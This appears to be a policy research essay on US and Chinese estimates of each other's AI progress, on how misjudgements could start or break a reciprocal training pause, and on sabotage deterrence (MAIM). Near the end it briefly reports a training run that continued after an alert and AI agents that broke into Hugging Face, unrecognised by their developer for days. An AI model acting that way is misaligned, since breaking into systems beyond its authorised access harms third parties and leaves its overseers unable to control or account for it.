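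Much of the shock came from reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it used to build R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers the final training of V3 but, as DeepSeek stated in the paper, leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each.

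American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models at the time, according to 80,000 Hours. If those figures also cover only the final run, DeepSeek had cut the cost severalfold. That was impressive, but it didn't show that a company could reach the frontier with $6 million.

R1 showed even less about whether export controls worked. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the first American controls. Washington banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, so R1 mainly showed what a skilled team could do with chips that China had been able to buy legally, and it didn't test the stricter rules that followed.

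Officials on both sides drew broader conclusions from the H800 chip. Liu and Widder compared how the two governments and their publics discussed DeepSeek. A US House committee treated the H800 as a gap in export controls and accused Nvidia of skirting them. Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, were more cautious, noting that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

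R1 also became an argument for deregulation. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, and Sacks cited the model as proof that Trump was right. But R1 can hardly have been the basis for that decision, since nobody in Washington had examined it yet.

DeepSeek had published its V3 paper, with the cost figure, in late December, almost a month before the market fell, so the surprise didn't come from secrecy. As with the calcium shipments that preceded the first Soviet atomic bomb, the evidence was available but didn't fit what most people believed about the rival's resources.

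The size of DeepSeek's cluster matters more than its cost for judging whether a rival has paused. Its 2,048 chips provided less than a thousandth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China can now use. A team as good as DeepSeek's could probably do important work at a site too small for most satellite analysts to notice.

Officials may be slow to learn from such surprises if they can explain them away. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well this July, Washington recast the achievement as theft, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The accusation may be partly true, but an official who attributes every Chinese success to copying never has to raise his estimate of what Chinese developers can do on their own.

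### Are Chinese leaders racing to the same goal?

China's government writes about AI mainly as a tool for the economy. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for use, with AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, although Minval notes that the meaning of these percentages isn't entirely clear. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

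The US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified threat assessment each year. The Cipher Brief describes the March 2026 edition as an urgent warning about China's AI. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, a goal similar to one Beijing announced in 2017. This judgement doesn't establish that China is racing to build AGI, because a country can become the most influential AI power by selling cheap models and robots to everyone else.

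Chinese companies sound more like their American rivals. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists and found that the old certainty about China's lack of interest in AGI was weakening. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes AGI as his aim. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and other developers have told investors that they hope to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Founders have good reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, but Liang was speaking privately, so his remarks probably weren't meant to impress Washington.

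Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of Thompson's interviewees, thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and admits he is an outlier in this. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sees a bigger difference between Americans and China's leaders. He thinks Americans interpret every new result as evidence about how close AGI is, while China's leaders approach the evidence without AGI already in mind. Both may be right, since Chorzempa is talking mostly about companies and Sheehan about the government.

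A lack of money and chips limits how far the companies can pursue their ambitions. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. Chinese scientists often expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that each country imagines a future built from what it already has, which for China means factories and for America means chips. She worries that neither will recognise what the other is building.

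China's leaders are therefore probably not racing to AGI the way many American officials assume, though some of China's best developers would like to. If so, Beijing could agree to stop frontier training without giving up its main economic goals, but DeepSeek would lose much more than the government would. An American agency that read only China's official plans would underestimate how hard such a company might lobby against a pause, or how tempted it might be to cheat.

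Developers' intentions can also change from month to month. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks over concerns about its hacking ability, then published them. An observer could cite the delay as proof that Chinese companies care about safety, or the release as proof that they don't care enough.

### Who gains from high and low estimates

AI companies have used the threat from China to ask for many things. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said a Californian safety-testing bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on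 training data. The publication Transformer concedes that some of the people making these arguments sincerely believe them.

Investors also have a stake. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay about the need to beat China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Chip sellers want the American government to have a different worry about China, that it will soon make good chips of its own. If it can, export controls achieve little and reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has called the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was advising Trump on AI in October, according to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026).

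The following month Huang briefly lost his job in a scandal over the head of Megaspeed, a customer whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. He told Congress that he hadn't believed she was a spy and hadn't given her sensitive information, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Days after his departure the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule that limits Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the month as one of "intelligence leaks, scandal, and power struggle". A leak about one executive is little evidence of how capable Chinese models are, but it can change how officials feel about China.

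The rule may also have deprived American agencies of some information. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, points out that when Chinese developers rented chips in friendly countries, the United States gained a potential way to see the data going in and out. The column offers no evidence that anyone used it. If an agency did, tighter controls would slow China's developers but also make them harder to monitor.

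Military and intelligence agencies can justify larger budgets by pointing to a stronger rival. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Agencies also know that Congress is likely to punish them for failing to foresee something like the Soviet bomb, while an overestimate may go unnoticed for years. This gives them a reason to estimate high even if nobody is seeking money.

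China specialists have less obvious interests. Those who study Chinese politics and talk to people in Beijing can do more of this work when relations are good, and their expertise is more valuable if China is complicated. Specialists in export controls are in demand when officials see China as dangerous. Advocates of a pause would benefit from low estimates of Chinese AI capability, because fear of China is the main objection to their proposal.

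Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that works on catastrophic risks, has funded people on different sides of the argument. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder. The foundation also funded two of the research institutes that, by Transformer's account, appear to have shaped the Biden administration's efforts to stay ahead of China. Its grants are therefore a poor guide to its grantees' conclusions.

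Beijing has reasons both to play up its AI and to play it down. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an arrival out of nowhere, and if foreigners believe that Chinese AI can thrive without American chips, American export controls look pointless. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force for prestige, and China's government could do the same with AI. But too much boasting may bring tighter controls, and under a pause triggered by China's progress, Chinese officials might prefer to understate that progress.

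A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it isn't enough to tell whether an estimate is right, as the US Army and Navy's low missile counts showed in 1961.

### One official for estimates and policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. In that post Clayton heads the American intelligence agencies and is the president's main adviser on their work. The new force, which he leads with three other officials, coordinates the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and it has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

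In the late 1950s, many senators and RAND analysts argued about missiles without having seen the best evidence. A good argument for Clayton's role is that Clayton can take secret evidence about Chinese AI straight to the people who decide policy, and tell them when they are misusing it. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the force isn't a conventional regulator. Clayton is also a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, and so has no career in AI to defend.

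The danger is that Clayton has already taken a side on whether to pause. The month before his appointment, he told CNBC that no American should think a pause was a good strategy, because other countries were still developing AI. He has also told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." An analyst who found that China had stopped training, or had never been racing, would be giving him evidence against his public position. Analysts can guess what their director would rather read, so their reports could change without an order from him.

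His two jobs could also push estimates of China's capability down. The force has to keep America in the lead, and as its head he would look more successful if China seemed to be falling behind. The arrangement could therefore bias estimates in either direction, which makes the bias hard for an outsider to correct.

In 2007 the agencies published a finding that Iran had halted its weapons programme, although it undercut President Bush's policy. The director at the time wasn't in charge of that policy. The law that created Clayton's post requires him to keep intelligence independent of political considerations, and no public evidence suggests that he has altered an estimate. But a president deciding whether China had kept to a pause would be asking an official who has publicly called pausing a bad idea.

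### How Beijing sees the United States

Chinese officials have to make the same judgements about America, but there is much less public evidence about how they make them. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers express fear that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. The studies don't necessarily reflect what Xi Jinping believes, but their number suggests that many researchers share the concern.

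Some American officials describe AI in ways that would confirm this fear. *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of the race, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Sheehan explains that such warnings rest on the idea that the first country to build superintelligence could disable its rival's nuclear and cyber capabilities. He says nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. But a Chinese analyst who took Bessent at his word could reasonably conclude that Washington expects to be able to do the same to China.

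That analyst might overestimate the danger, as Americans did with Soviet missiles. He could also underestimate Washington's leverage. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips provide two-fifths of China's AI computing power and raises the question of whether Xi knows the numbers. If subordinates have told him that China no longer needs American chips, he may expect export controls to do less damage than they will.

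Each side can also mistake an offer to cooperate for a trick. Svab, writing for The Epoch Times, reports that Beijing suspects American safety initiatives are designed to find out what Chinese AI can do and where it is vulnerable. This is weak evidence, because his sources are anonymous and the newspaper is strongly hostile to the Chinese government, though such a suspicion would not be surprising. On the American side, NIPP describes WAICO, the global AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed, as a structure in which Beijing would set the rules behind the language of multilateral cooperation.

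American rhetoric may already be undercutting Chinese officials and scholars who would support a pause. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published its AI plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant told the group that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

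## What does a wrong estimate do to a reciprocal pause?

The same mistake about a rival can trigger a pause or prevent one, depending on what a government has promised. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China in AI but estimates its lead at five. If it has promised to pause once China comes within six months, it will pause too early. If it has promised to pause only while it is at least six months ahead, it will keep training even though its actual lead meets that condition.

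The table shows the effects of overestimating and underestimating a rival under four promises. Overestimating means believing that the rival is more advanced, or more active, than it is.

| Promise | Effect of overestimating the rival | Effect of underestimating the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the rival pauses | The pause never starts, because the rival seems to be still training | One side stops alone |
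| Pause once the rival comes within N months | The pause starts early | The pause starts late, perhaps after the rival has overtaken |
| Pause only while N months ahead | The pause never starts, or ends while the lead is still big enough | The pause continues after the lead has shrunk below N months |
| Stay paused while the rival complies | One side leaves over a false alarm | One side stays paused while the rival cheats |

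Some of these promises already exist in rough form. Anthropic has committed to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if it is confident that other developers are doing so, which resembles a promise to pause if the rival pauses. Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States is closer to a promise to pause only while ahead.

A promise to pause that depends on how far behind the rival is gives the rival a reason to mislead. If China wanted the Americans to pause, it would exaggerate its progress if they had promised to pause once it got close, and hide its progress if they had promised to pause only while they kept their lead. Even without deception, the estimated lag may depend on the choice of test, since this summer's estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone ranged from about two months to almost seven.

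When each side has promised to match the other, a wrong estimate can become true. If Washington wrongly concludes that China is still training, the US keeps training. China correctly sees this and resumes its own training. American analysts then find Chinese training runs, which seem to confirm the original estimate. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how imperfect observation of an adversary's actions can produce spirals of this kind, as well as traps and repeated cycles of conflict.

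### What one alarm means

The figures in the rest of this calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI pause. Before looking at any evidence, a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Its analysts check every three months. They raise an alarm 70 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it is honest.

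O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies a standard rule of probability to this problem for arms treaties. If *p* is the chance of cheating before the check, *h* the chance of an alarm when the rival is cheating and *f* the chance of an alarm when it is honest, then

chance of cheating after an alarm = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The probability that a rival is cheating, given an alarm, is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44 per cent. Among 1,000 such rivals, the 100 cheats would set off 70 alarms and the 900 honest ones would set off 90. A single alarm therefore more than quadruples the probability of cheating, but the rival is still more likely to be honest.

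How likely a government should think cheating is after an alarm depends heavily on what it believed beforehand. After the same alarm, an official who had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent should raise it to about 7 per cent, while one who had put it at 30 per cent should raise it to 75 per cent. O'Neill points out that two groups can rationally reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A dispute in Washington over whether China had broken a pause might therefore come mostly from different prior beliefs about China, in which case better satellite pictures wouldn't settle it.

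O'Neill also objects to describing a monitoring system only by how often it catches violations. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained that intelligence agencies used "high confidence" to mean a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation. But analysts could detect 100 per cent of violations by declaring one at every check, and the treaty would collapse. Anyone who quotes a detection rate for a pause should also give the false-alarm rate.

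Better monitoring can make an alarm less convincing. A rival that knows about the improvement is less likely to cheat, so the observer has more reason to suspect a false alarm. Suppose new methods raise the detection rate from 70 to 90 per cent with no change in the false alarm rate, and this deters the rival enough to cut the prior chance of cheating from 10 per cent to 2. The chance that the rival is cheating, given an alarm, would then fall from 44 per cent to about 16. O'Neill concludes that a government can sensibly prefer a system that leaves it less certain. Wittman, in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, describes a related paradox in which governments use verification technology less often as it improves.

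### When to leave

An alarm doesn't tell a government what to do, because that also depends on the cost of each mistake. O'Neill's rule is to accuse the other side when accusing has the higher expected value, and the same reasoning works for leaving a pause. Let L_f be the loss from a false alarm, meaning what a government throws away by leaving when the rival was honest. Let L_m be the loss from a miss, meaning what it suffers by staying when the rival is cheating. If *q* is its current estimate of the chance of cheating, leaving has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)L_f and staying has an expected loss of *q*L_m. The government should leave when staying is worse, which happens when

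*q* > L_f / (L_f + L_m)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold for leaving is 50 per cent, and a single alarm isn't enough to reach it. If a false alarm is three times worse than a miss, perhaps because leaving would restart a dangerous race, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. If a miss is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The government's prior suspicion is already that high, so it would have no reason to join the pause without some evidence. One check that raises no alarm would reduce the chance of cheating to about 3.6 per cent and make joining worthwhile.

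Many American officials probably think a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, because they believe that whoever builds superhuman AI first will dominate. A Chinese official who believes the same of America would have an equally low threshold. Such officials could still keep to a pause, but only if they were reassured often or had very little suspicion to begin with.

Over time, a government that leaves a pause at the first alarm will almost certainly leave an honest partner. If each quarterly check of an honest rival has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. If both sides are honest and each checks the other, the chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm is about 81 per cent, so fewer than one in five such pauses would last two years.

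Requiring two alarms in a row makes false alarms much rarer. The chance that an honest rival sets off two consecutive alarms in eight checks is about 6 per cent, and two such alarms would raise the estimated chance that the rival is cheating from 10 to about 84 per cent. But the rule is slow to catch a cheat. A rival that starts cheating just after a check would set off its first alarm after about four months on average, and its first pair of consecutive alarms after about ten. CAISI's tests put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones, so a rival that trained at the leader's old pace for those ten months could close the gap before the leader responded.

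### Errors that repeat

Analysts carry their assumptions from one quarterly check to the next, but these calculations treat the checks as independent. The belief in a missile gap lasted for years largely because analysts kept basing their estimates on the same beliefs about what Soviet leaders wanted. In a pause, analysts who mistake an ordinary cloud business for secret training in March will probably make the same mistake in June.

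Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 10 per cent overall, but after one false alarm the chance of another at the next check is 60 per cent. The chance that an honest rival sets off two in a row within eight checks then rises from about 6 per cent to 20 per cent. Two alarms also become much weaker evidence of cheating, because the second adds almost nothing to the first. An honest rival now has a 6 per cent chance of setting off alarms at two given consecutive checks, up from 1 per cent. If a cheat's chance is still 49 per cent, the probability that a rival is cheating after both alarms falls from about 84 per cent to 48 per cent.

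Analysts can also miss the same site repeatedly. A detection rate of 70 per cent could mean that every cheat faces a 70 per cent chance of discovery each quarter. It could also mean that analysts would find seven in ten hidden sites immediately and never find the rest, because those sites are underground or in an ordinary warehouse. In that case, three in ten cheats would go undetected however long the pause lasted, so the average time to discovery would be meaningless. Years of checks that found nothing would then reassure a government much less than the formula implies.

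### Punishing a partner who is probably honest

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit output but can't see what the others produce. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms see only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing too much, or that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

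No firm cheats in this model, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is low. The firms know that low demand is to blame, but they still carry out the punishment because each would gain by cheating if low prices were ignored. In Green and Porter's example, firms compare prices weekly, and each week the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger. A price war would happen about once a year and last ten weeks. Those values are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

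O'Neill's argument and this one support different responses to an alarm. If monitoring deters a rival well, an alarm is probably false, which is a reason not to punish the rival. But a rival that expects to go unpunished has less reason to keep to the pause. A government therefore has to consider how its response will affect the rival's future behavior, as well as whether the rival broke the pause this time.

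Green and Porter's formula also shows what different punishments cost. Let γ be the value to a party of one period of cooperation, δ the value of a period of competition, β the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, and F the chance that a false alarm interrupts cooperation. If cooperation resumes T periods after the alarm, the arrangement is worth

V = δ/(1 − β) + (γ − δ) / (1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

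The first part is what a party would get if nobody ever cooperated, and the second is the extra value of cooperating. In an AI pause, a period of competition would be a quarter in which both sides train. The values here are again illustrative, with F at 10 per cent and β at 0.95. If each false alarm suspended the pause for one quarter, the parties would keep about 91 per cent of the extra value available without false alarms. If the first false alarm ended the pause for good, they would keep only about 34 per cent.

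The short suspension deters less cheating than a permanent end does, though it otherwise seems clearly better. If a rival cheats for a single quarter, its chance of setting off an alarm rises from 10 to 70 per cent. The threat of a one-quarter suspension would deter it only if its gain from cheating were less than about half the extra value it gets from a quarter of cooperation rather than competition. The threat of a permanent end would deter cheating that gained it up to almost four times that extra value. Two governments that expected large gains from cheating would need harsh punishments, and would then lose many honest pauses to false alarms.

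Green and Porter acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive. They assume a stable industry in which firms can choose only how much to produce, so they can't single out one firm for punishment. All the firms see the same price, which reflects their conduct imperfectly.

The last assumption fits a pause well, but the assumption of a shared price doesn't. American and Chinese agencies would each have a secret estimate, so Washington might resume training as an agreed punishment and Beijing, having seen no alarm, might take this for cheating. The assumption of stability is also doubtful, because a developer that trained for three months would keep the better model, whereas firms can return to roughly where they were after a price war.

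### Answering a rival's gesture

Two governments might slow down step by step without agreeing on a trigger. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated an arms race in which one state builds a little less and hopes the other will follow. The first state doesn't know whether its opponent will match the change, keep building whatever happens, or respond cautiously with a smaller step of its own.

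Suppose two states have each been adding six weapons a year, and one adds only two. Under the simulation's rule for a cautious opponent, the other state's next increase is halfway between the two states' last increases, so it adds four. If its intelligence service estimates that the first state added four weapons instead of two, it adds five. If the estimate is six, it adds six. In that last case, the first state has added four fewer weapons than usual and seen no response, so it could easily decide that its opponent will never slow down.

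Downs and Rocke included some bias in how the states judge each other. They thought that assuming less would be historically naive, and that a larger bias "makes tacit bargaining almost impossible". They also started both states at the building rate each preferred, so the simulated race couldn't get much worse. A failed AI pause might be more dangerous, for example if one side raced to make up for time it thought it had lost.

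Gestures may be even harder to read in AI. A state can dismantle bombers in view of a satellite, but satellite images wouldn't show a developer moving a third of its chips from training to serving customers. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list problems of control among the obstacles to slowing an arms race, alongside imperfect intelligence and deliberate deception. OpenAI's run that continued after an alert in September was a small example of a control problem. If a foreign agency had detected a run like that during a pause, it would have correctly identified the activity but misjudged the intention behind it.

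### When accurate information makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which better estimates of a rival often do harm. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds. When enmity is at its maximum of one, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

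The paper compares three levels of information. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, its formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities.

Public knowledge of capabilities does the most harm when the teams are close. A leader that knows its rival is just behind cuts safety to stay in front, whereas one that doesn't know how close its rival is does so only if its own capability is low, since a capable team can expect to win anyway. Public knowledge can instead lower the risk when the teams dislike each other less. At half the maximum enmity and with μ equal to 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent when each team knows only about itself.

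Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a race in which luck matters. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. For a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6, and 98 per cent if it is 20. When small leads are less decisive, states gain less by cutting safety.

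Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how decisive the race is. In the case they plot, public information becomes the riskier arrangement once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 6. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but governments can hardly choose to be ignorant of their own programmes.

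People who think a small lead in AI would be decisive, for example because AI could soon improve itself, should therefore worry that accurate estimates might speed up the race. Chinese and American AI systems are only months apart on most tests, and the theoretical models of the race predict the most corner-cutting when rivals are this close. Someone who thinks luck and slow adoption matter more than a small lead can worry less about publishing the estimates.

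Both models are less useful for understanding what happens when an estimate is wrong, because they assume that whatever states know is correct, even if incomplete, and that states understand the range of capabilities a rival might have. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile gap as a case where a state thought it was behind and took more risks. It illustrates the damage an overestimate can do, but it is not a very good test of their result, since the Americans were misinformed about the Soviet force rather than simply uncertain. Neither model includes an option to pause, so they can show how information changes the temptation to race, but not whether a promise to stop would hold.

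Their historical comparison of a public launch with a secret programme is more useful. The launch of Sputnik made Eisenhower speed up an American satellite project that he hadn't treated as urgent. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals didn't start a race in response. Secrecy sometimes prevents an alarmed reaction, but a government that relied on secrecy during a pause would look the same as one that was cheating if its rival found out.

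### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage any foreign AI project that seems likely to give its owner dominance, and that fear of sabotage can deter everyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Sabotage might start with cyberattacks and, in the worst case, escalate to missile strikes on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a reciprocal slowdown, though probably a temporary one. MAIM needs no treaty, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says its stability depends on whether each side can see and sabotage enough of the other's work.

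In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see enough of each other's AI progress. He argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of it because better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Analysts might also miss a breakthrough because it came too fast or happened in one of many scattered laboratories. Spying on a rival to monitor its progress can provoke it, since the same access can be used to steal its secrets.

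Arnold gives examples of overestimating and underestimating a rival. American agencies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. They might then sabotage China's AI development, and China might retaliate. Or they might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. Each side would also be tempted to attack first, knowing that the other might attack on weak evidence.

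In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race for superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They would reduce it with inspections, talks about where the limits lie, and responses that start mild and escalate. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

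The exit rule shows why Arnold's objection is serious. Here L_f is the loss from a needless attack, and L_m is the loss from letting a rival reach superintelligence, which supporters of MAIM think could end a state's independence. If L_m is 99 times L_f, the threshold for attacking is a 1 per cent chance that the rival is cheating. With the illustrative figures used above, that chance would still be 3.6 per cent after the rival had passed one check and about 1.2 per cent after two, so the government would attack in either case. Only a third quiet check in a row would bring the chance below the threshold.

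Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that a government with those fears would be dangerous under any arrangement. But a government that has prepared sabotage and announced that it will use it can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that hasn't. Their escalation ladder is a stronger answer, because asking for an explanation does little harm if the rival is innocent. A government can therefore ask on weak evidence and keep severe measures for strong evidence.

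Escalating step by step takes time, though. They cite projections that AI doing its own research would need months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves plenty of time to respond. They would be right if it took years, but if it took six months, a government that waited for two quarterly alarms in a row would usually be too late.

Their argument for ambiguous limits is less convincing. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, so a vague threat can deter an attack on it. Fully automated AI research, the activity they most want to deter, could begin inside a data centre without any outward change. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits are both unclear and impossible to monitor, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast them with the clear line of a nuclear attack. A limit that is either vague or hard to observe can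 probably still deter, but one that is both gives the rival little idea of what will provoke an attack.

Even the victim of sabotage might misjudge what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM works whether or not anybody can identify the saboteur, because the project stops either way. But the victim still has to decide whether to retaliate. OpenAI took days to realise that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were its own. Under MAIM, a government might mistake a similar accident for a foreign attack and retaliate.

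Sabotage may also become harder to keep small in scale. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and that this would be dangerously unstable. In a false alarm, a government would then have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can lead to agreements, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. That is plausible, and the threat of attack might make some governments more willing to promise a pause, but it wouldn't improve their estimates. A government that left a pause over a false alarm could offer to stop training again the following month, but if it had bombed an honest rival's data centre, it would have little hope of restarting the pause.

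## Can estimates be made reliable enough to act on?

A government can improve how its own analysts work before it asks a rival for anything. Intelligence agencies already give ranges instead of single numbers, state how confident they are and record dissents.

These habits didn't prevent the missile gap. The estimate of June 1961 included a range and a correct dissent, but every number in the range depended on the same guess about how many Soviet launch sites the analysts had missed. Without that guess, the range would have been 8 to 24 launchers instead of 50 to 100. Readers would have learned more from a list of key assumptions that gave, for each one, the figure the analysts would have reached if it was wrong.

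Analysts can also write down in advance what would change their minds. If the Hyland panel on Soviet missiles had agreed beforehand that fewer than 20 new tests would lower its forecast, its members would have found it harder to keep their figure of 400 to 500 missiles when the Soviets carried out only 15.

Before an AI pause, American analysts could list what they would expect to see if China complied, such as growing capacity at Horinger, steady power use and the release of a few models trained before the pause. Nobody could then cite these things as signs of cheating six months later. The analysts could also list what they would rarely see if China complied, such as a large new model whose main training data ran well past the start of the pause.

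### Team B

A government can ask a separate group to examine the same evidence. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the National Intelligence Estimates understated Soviet progress on strategic weapons. It proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, the CIA director, persuaded the board to look first at an estimate already in progress. His successor, George Bush, agreed to try the competitive analysis in 1976.

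The exercise known as Team B involved three outside teams, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Two worked on technical questions and had a useful exchange with the agencies' analysts. The third, on Soviet objectives, did worse. Its members came from only one part of the range of expert opinion, so the committee considered the outcome "predetermined". They also spent much of their time criticising old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate the team's prominent, articulate members, and somebody leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

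Senator Gary Hart went further in his separate view, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies' own drafting team already included people with different views and had more members from the Defense Department than from the CIA or the State Department.

The committee didn't judge whose estimates were right, but critics of Team B have since compared its forecasts with what the Soviets built. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when they had deployed 235. Team B also claimed, without evidence, that the Soviets were working on a submarine that sonar couldn't detect. Supporters of this claim treated the lack of evidence as a reason to worry more. They suggested the submarine might already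 be in service because it seemed to have evaded detection, according to the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank.

Both critics also cite a 1989 CIA review, which found that the agencies' own estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. If the review is right, Team B was pushing the estimates in the wrong direction. The advisory board may have been reacting to the forecasts of the 1960s, which had been too low.

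Competing analysis can also become a way to bypass the intelligence agencies. Mitchell's *Team B Intelligence Coups* traces a line from Team B to the Iraq war, when unofficial groups sent misleading assessments straight to policymakers.

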